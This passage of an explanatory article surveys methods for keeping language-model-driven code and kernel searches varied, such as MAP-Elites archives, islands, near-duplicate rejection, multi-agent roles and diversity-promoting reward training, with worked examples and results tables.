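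Terwiesch and colleagues found that personas, design constraints and the same method of revising titles brought the variety of the model's ideas close to the human level, but not above it. The two studies used different tasks and different measures of variety, so they don't necessarily conflict. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 also helped. The model's coverage of the range rose without levelling off and came close to human coverage, although some areas that people had explored remained hard for the model to reach.

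In one of the most successful methods in that study, the outside material came from people, who identified needs that existing products didn't meet. An AI agent then proposed solutions. A need defines the problem but not the solution, so it can lead the model to ideas it wouldn't otherwise propose while keeping them useful to someone.

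## Archives, several models and retraining

A good prompt can lead a model to an unfamiliar design, but that helps little if the search loop discards the first slow attempt. An engineer can change the loop to keep such attempts, add other models that make different proposals, or retrain the model to propose rare designs more often.

### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, keeps an archive of candidates in a grid, with at most one candidate per cell. OpenEvolve and several other search programs use it. The engineer picks descriptors, which are features that software can measure for every candidate, and divides each into ranges. Suppose a kernel search uses the length of the code and whether the kernel uses the chip's shared memory. After some turns, the archive holds three kernels, with these running times in microseconds:

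| | Under 50 lines | 50 to 100 lines | Over 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared memory | 100 | 91 | empty |
| Shared memory | empty | 140 | empty |

The model then writes three more kernels, all of which give correct answers:

- The first has 80 lines, uses shared memory and takes 120 microseconds. It only has to beat the 140-microsecond kernel in its own cell, so it goes in.
- The second has 85 lines, uses no shared memory and takes 95 microseconds. It is faster than the first, but it loses to the 91-microsecond kernel in its cell, and the search discards it.
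- The third has 130 lines, uses shared memory and takes 300 microseconds. Its cell is empty, so it goes in.

For the next prompt, the software picks one of the four occupied cells at random and shows the model the kernel stored there. Half the time, that kernel uses shared memory. A search that always revised the fastest kernel would never show the model a kernel that uses shared memory.

The drawback of this variety is that the 300-microsecond kernel gets as many turns as the 91-microsecond one. With 64 occupied cells, the fastest kernel would be the parent only once in 64 turns. Many systems compromise. According to *AdaEvolve* (2026), OpenEvolve by default spends 70% of its turns exploiting good programs and 30% exploring.

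The archive preserves only the differences that its descriptors measure. In *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-ranking formulas, the descriptors are code length and edit distance from the other programs, neither of which identifies a design principle. In the example above, an 80-line kernel that split the work in a new way, but used no shared memory and took 200 microseconds, would lose its cell to the 91-microsecond kernel. Adding 30 lines of unnecessary code, however, could give an old design a second cell, so a full grid may contain just one design principle.

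Like KernelFoundry's store, an archive can't keep a kind of candidate that the model has never written, though a stored parent may happen to lead the model towards one. A candidate must also work to be stored. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search of 1,500 turns in which only about 12% of the model's proposals passed the tests and entered the archive.

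An archive should help most with promising designs that start badly. The kernel searches that Ran and colleagues studied often dropped a new route when its first kernel was slow. A search with an archive cell for each route would have kept that first kernel and returned to it.

### Islands and near-duplicates

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source search program from Sakana AI, also guards against collapse by dividing its search into islands, separate populations that develop in parallel and occasionally exchange programs. The best program on each island cannot move to another, which makes it harder for one program to take over all of them. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) shows an agent the best programs from two neighbouring islands and lets it decide whether to use them.

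Islands keep populations apart, but they don't change the model's bias toward certain solutions. ShinkaEvolve's islands all start from the same program, so each may independently settle on the same common principle. Islands also divide the evaluation budget, so with 200 evaluations and five islands, each gets 40.

ShinkaEvolve also gives neglected programs a better chance of becoming parents. If F is a program's score, F_med the median score and N the number of children it already has, its chance of selection is proportional to

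1/(1 + exp(−λ(F − F_med))) × 1/(1 + N)

The constant λ sets how much the score matters. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for a fast kernel with 17 children and 0.2 for a slow kernel with none. Their weights are 0.05 and 0.2, so the slow kernel is four times as likely to be the next parent.

The third protection rejects near-duplicates before they are evaluated. The software converts each new program into an embedding and compares it with the other programs on the island. If any similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. This can raise the share of evaluations that go to rare families. If half of all proposals are near-copies of common designs, rejecting them doubles a rare family's share from 0.001 to 0.002, and its chance of appearing among 200 evaluated programs rises from 18% to 33%. The search needs twice as many model calls to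 produce those 200 programs, which is worthwhile when each evaluation takes hours.

However, the filter compares code, so it can miss that two very different programs follow the same principle. It can also treat different kinds of answers as similar, because their embeddings can be very close, as in Fang and colleagues' number puzzles.

### Whether these changes improve the final score

Lange and colleagues tested their changes on circle packing, where the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Rejecting near-duplicates gave substantially better results than accepting everything, and the extra judge added little. Weighted selection of parents also beat always revising the best program, an approach that improved results quickly and then stalled.

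A much larger experiment found no such advantage for complicated search programs. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, argue that most comparisons use too few runs to separate a real improvement from luck. They started with a greedy search that always revises the best program so far, then added the parts of OpenEvolve step by step. They tested 30 search programs, including some based on tree search, with four open models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

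For each search program, they estimated how often its best result from five runs would beat the greedy search's best on at least seven of the 12 combinations of model and problem. A very small change, picking a random earlier program as the parent in 20% of turns, had the highest figure, 91%. With so many search programs tested, one could do this well by chance, and the result was not significant after correcting for this. The full OpenEvolve design, with its archive and islands, had the lowest figure, 3%.

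This is strong evidence against adopting the whole package by default, but weaker evidence against archives. Gupta and colleagues added MAP-Elites and put extra programs in the prompt in the same step, so they can't separate the two effects. The models had only 3 to 120 billion weights, and refinement may help more on the three problems than it would in a kernel search.

AdaEvolve provides a narrower test of islands. On circle packing, two fixed islands scored 2.619 and five scored 2.589. On a signal-processing task, five did better, scoring 0.609 to 0.551, but that difference is smaller than the variation among the five-island runs. Removing a different component lowered scores the most on both tasks. That component changes the prompt by adding new tactics, which a model writes when progress stalls.

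In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that don't use scores to guide the search. One draws independent programs and keeps the best. The other repeatedly shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the ranking is uncertain, but any large advantage should have been visible.

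The information the researchers gave the model mattered more. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, where lower scores are better, every method reached 0.3521, and every method improved to 0.3482 after Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered more functions.

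Variety may be more useful between searches than within one. Gupta and colleagues simulated starting 12 different search programs and stopping the weaker ones at three checkpoints, leaving five, then two, then one. This averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete greedy searches with the same total budget. Five different searches without early stopping averaged 84.54%, so most of the small gain came from moving the budget to the searches that were doing well.

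### Steering towards empty cells

Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF), from 2024, was an early attempt to apply archives to open-ended text. Language models both wrote the stories and judged which cell each belonged in, so the archive could use descriptors that no simple program could measure. In an ordinary archive, a cell stays empty until the model happens to produce a candidate that fits it. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a successor to QDAIF, called QD-LLM, that tries to steer the model towards the empty cells.

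QD-LLM changes the prompt by inserting eight extra vectors ahead of the task. A language model converts every token into a vector before processing it, but these extra vectors needn't correspond to any real token. They contain 32,768 numbers in total. QD-LLM changes these numbers at random, blends the vectors of two stored programs, or aims for a region of the archive with few programs. For the last method, it tries small changes in eight random directions, observes how the output's descriptors change, and adjusts the vectors to move the descriptors toward that region.

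Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B on 164 short Python problems. Coverage is the share of the archive's cells that contain a program.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.19 |
| Plain MAP-Elites | 0.18 |
| QDAIF | 0.28 |
| QD-LLM without evolving the vectors | 0.35 |
| QD-LLM | 0.41 |

Plain MAP-Elites covered no more cells than ordinary sampling, as we would expect if the model rarely writes anything new. Evolving the vectors accounts for a little under half of QD-LLM's lead over QDAIF. Some of the added variety was in the approach to the problem, since 23% of QD-LLM's cells contained recursive solutions, versus 8% of QDAIF's.

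The experiment can't show whether QD-LLM finds better programs, because each program either passed or failed. Two of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the method. Guo and colleagues define an archive's total score as the sum of the scores in its cells, and report an average of 26.3. If 41% of the 1,024 cells contain a program, the archive holds about 420 programs, so most must have failed their tests unless the researchers rescaled the total. They also report 590 model calls for 500 evaluations, but aiming takes nine calls and the software aims in about a third of turns, which would add more than 1,500 calls.

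### Several models and groups of agents

Using a second model helps if it often proposes solutions that the first rarely proposes. Suppose the probability that a draw belongs to a useful family of solutions is 0.001 for one model and 0.02 for another. A hundred draws from each have an 88% chance of finding the family, compared with 18% for 200 draws from the first model alone. If both models rarely propose the family, combining them barely helps, and Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models often give similar answers. In Ran and colleagues' molecular searches, GPT-4o and Gemini together did no better than GPT-4o alone.

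ShinkaEvolve learns which models to call during the search, favouring those whose programs improve on their parents. Lange and colleagues describe the gain over a fixed mixture of models as slight in one part of the paper and significant in another. The rule gives no credit for a new design that starts out slower than its parent, so it could favour models that refine existing designs well over models that propose different ones.

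Many systems instead have several copies of one model discuss a problem in different roles. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 research proposals from such groups, which mostly used DeepSeek-V3. For each arrangement, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, with each discussion producing one proposal.

| Group | Vendi Score |
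|---|---|
| Early-career researchers only | 8.08 |
| Juniors led by a senior expert | 6.93 |
| Mixed levels of seniority | 6.08 |
| No roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses variety. The contrast between the top and bottom rows fits that conclusion, but groups with a senior leader produced more varied proposals than groups with no roles. In a separate test where all the agents spoke as equals, senior roles led to more variety than junior ones. Roles clearly affect variety, but seniority alone doesn't explain how. A language model also rated the experts' proposals higher in quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for those of the early-career groups.

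They also report that larger groups use their agents less efficiently. The Vendi Score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. The total scores were therefore about 3.1 and 3.3, so the larger groups' proposals were slightly more varied. Each discussion produced one proposal regardless of group size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

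Discussions among agents began with the most varied ideas when every agent wrote alone before seeing the others' work. Splitting the agents into small, changing subgroups preserved more disagreement later on. A search could likewise have several agents write designs independently before any of them sees the current best design.

Chen and colleagues also found less variety in stronger, more heavily post-trained models, but those models differ in many ways. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison within the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

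### Rewarding rare answers more

Retraining can make rare designs more likely without help from the prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a small change to reward training called inverse probability scaling. The software draws a group of answers to one problem and divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer:

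new reward = reward / max(share of the group, ε)

The constant ε stops very rare answers from dominating training. Suppose 12 of 16 answers give correct solution A, two give correct solution B, and two are wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a very small ε, each A answer gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B answer gets 1/0.125, or 8. Both solutions then receive a total of 16, so A no longer gets more reinforcement just for being common.

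In theory, each answer's probability ends up proportional to its reward. Two kernels with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would have probabilities of about 53% and 47%, whereas ordinary training with a weak penalty can nearly eliminate the second. MARA, which also adjusts rewards, instead makes all answers above a quality threshold equally likely. Proportional probabilities could be a drawback when there are many mediocre answers. One kernel with a reward of 1 among 1,000 with a reward of 0.5 would be drawn only 0.2% of the time.

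The paper tested the method on problems with a known list of valid answers and measured what share of those answers the trained model produced.

| Task | Ordinary reward training | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit some observations | 9.5% | 61% |

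Results on molecules are more directly relevant to search, because they count high-scoring solutions. On one task, a standard method called REINVENT found 418 different molecules with a score above 0.85, and the new method found 1,580 with the same number of evaluations. On a harder task, REINVENT found none above 0.85 and the new method found 20 on average, though the number varied a lot over three runs.

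The correction works only if the software can tell when two answers are the same. If all 16 kernels in a group have different text, each makes up 1/16 of the group and the correction changes nothing. An engineer would have to count how many kernels use each principle instead, which brings back the problem of choosing descriptors.

### Training a model to play numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one model to answer differently depending on a number in its prompt. The model answers each request six times, with the prompt assigning it role 1, role 2 and so on. Each answer earns a reward for quality. It also earns a reward for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality exceeds a threshold based on the original model's answers to that request. Without this condition, the model could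 earn rewards for answers that are merely strange.

After training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 tries, up from about 18. On four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, the average embedding distance between its answers rose from 0.164 to 0.419. Giving the untrained model the same numbered roles had a smaller effect. Accuracy on general tests, measured without role numbers, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, so an engineer could use the roles when exploring and leave them out when refining.

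The embedding distance closely resembles what the training rewarded. A separate measure of difference from a trained classifier rose only from 0.427 to 0.482. Variety hardly improved on the test closest to research planning, in which the model proposes a paper based on earlier ones. When the model reasoned before answering, variety increased more, but the model's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. As with random seeds, six roles can multiply the effective number of kinds by at most six.

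### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Springer and colleagues' remedy addresses the narrow demonstrations that seem to have caused most of the loss in the Olmo models. They separate what an answer is about, z, from how the model writes it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the aim is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

Here R is the base model's broad distribution over subjects, and Q is the way of answering that post-training teaches. During the first stage of training, short tags for features such as topic, location and characters come before each passage. The post-training demonstrations also have tags, but post-training almost never adjusts the model's predictions of them. The model therefore learns to write like the demonstrations without learning to choose the same subjects. To answer a request, it first writes tags and then an answer that fits them.

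In stories written by a model with 2.5 billion weights, features such as genre and location had an average entropy of 8.56 before post-training. It fell to 6.88 with ordinary post-training but only to 8.30 with the tags, which prevented about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on general tests was almost the same with both methods. Leaving out the tags when the model wrote stories lowered the entropy to 7.01, so most of the benefit comes from choosing a subject first. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags for mathematics could describe a proof strategy, but they haven't tested this.

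In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) change only the later training and test whether varied answers solve more problems. They train a model on several correct answers to each question and add random noise to the vectors of a few special tokens, so that different noise can lead to different answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 95.1% of one set of Python problems, compared with 93.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 94.5% with an older method that also adds noise. The gain over the older method is too small to show that the model found approaches it would otherwise have missed.

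### Cost and access

| Remedy | Main added cost | Who can use it | Effect on the best solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive or islands | Turns spent on weaker candidates | Anyone running a search | No consistent gain |
| Rejecting near-duplicates | More model calls per evaluation | Anyone running a search | Better on circle packing |
| Evolving prompt vectors | More model calls | Mainly users of open-weight models | Not tested |
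| Several models | Depends on the models' prices | Anyone with access to them | Mixed |
| Inverse probability scaling | Reward training | Anyone who can train the model and group its answers | More high-scoring molecules |
| Numbered roles | Reward training with a quality model | Anyone who can train the model | Not tested in a search |
| Tags from the first stage of training | Tagging the data and training from the start | Developers of base models | Not tested in a search |

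The first two remedies work with any model, including commercial ones whose weights are private. The retraining experiments used much smaller models, with at most nine billion weights for the numbered roles and 2.5 billion for the tags. An engineer who retrains an open model may therefore gain variety but lose some of the ability needed to make an unfamiliar design work. None of these studies ran a retrained small model and an unmodified frontier model in the same search, so they can't show which would find the better kernel.
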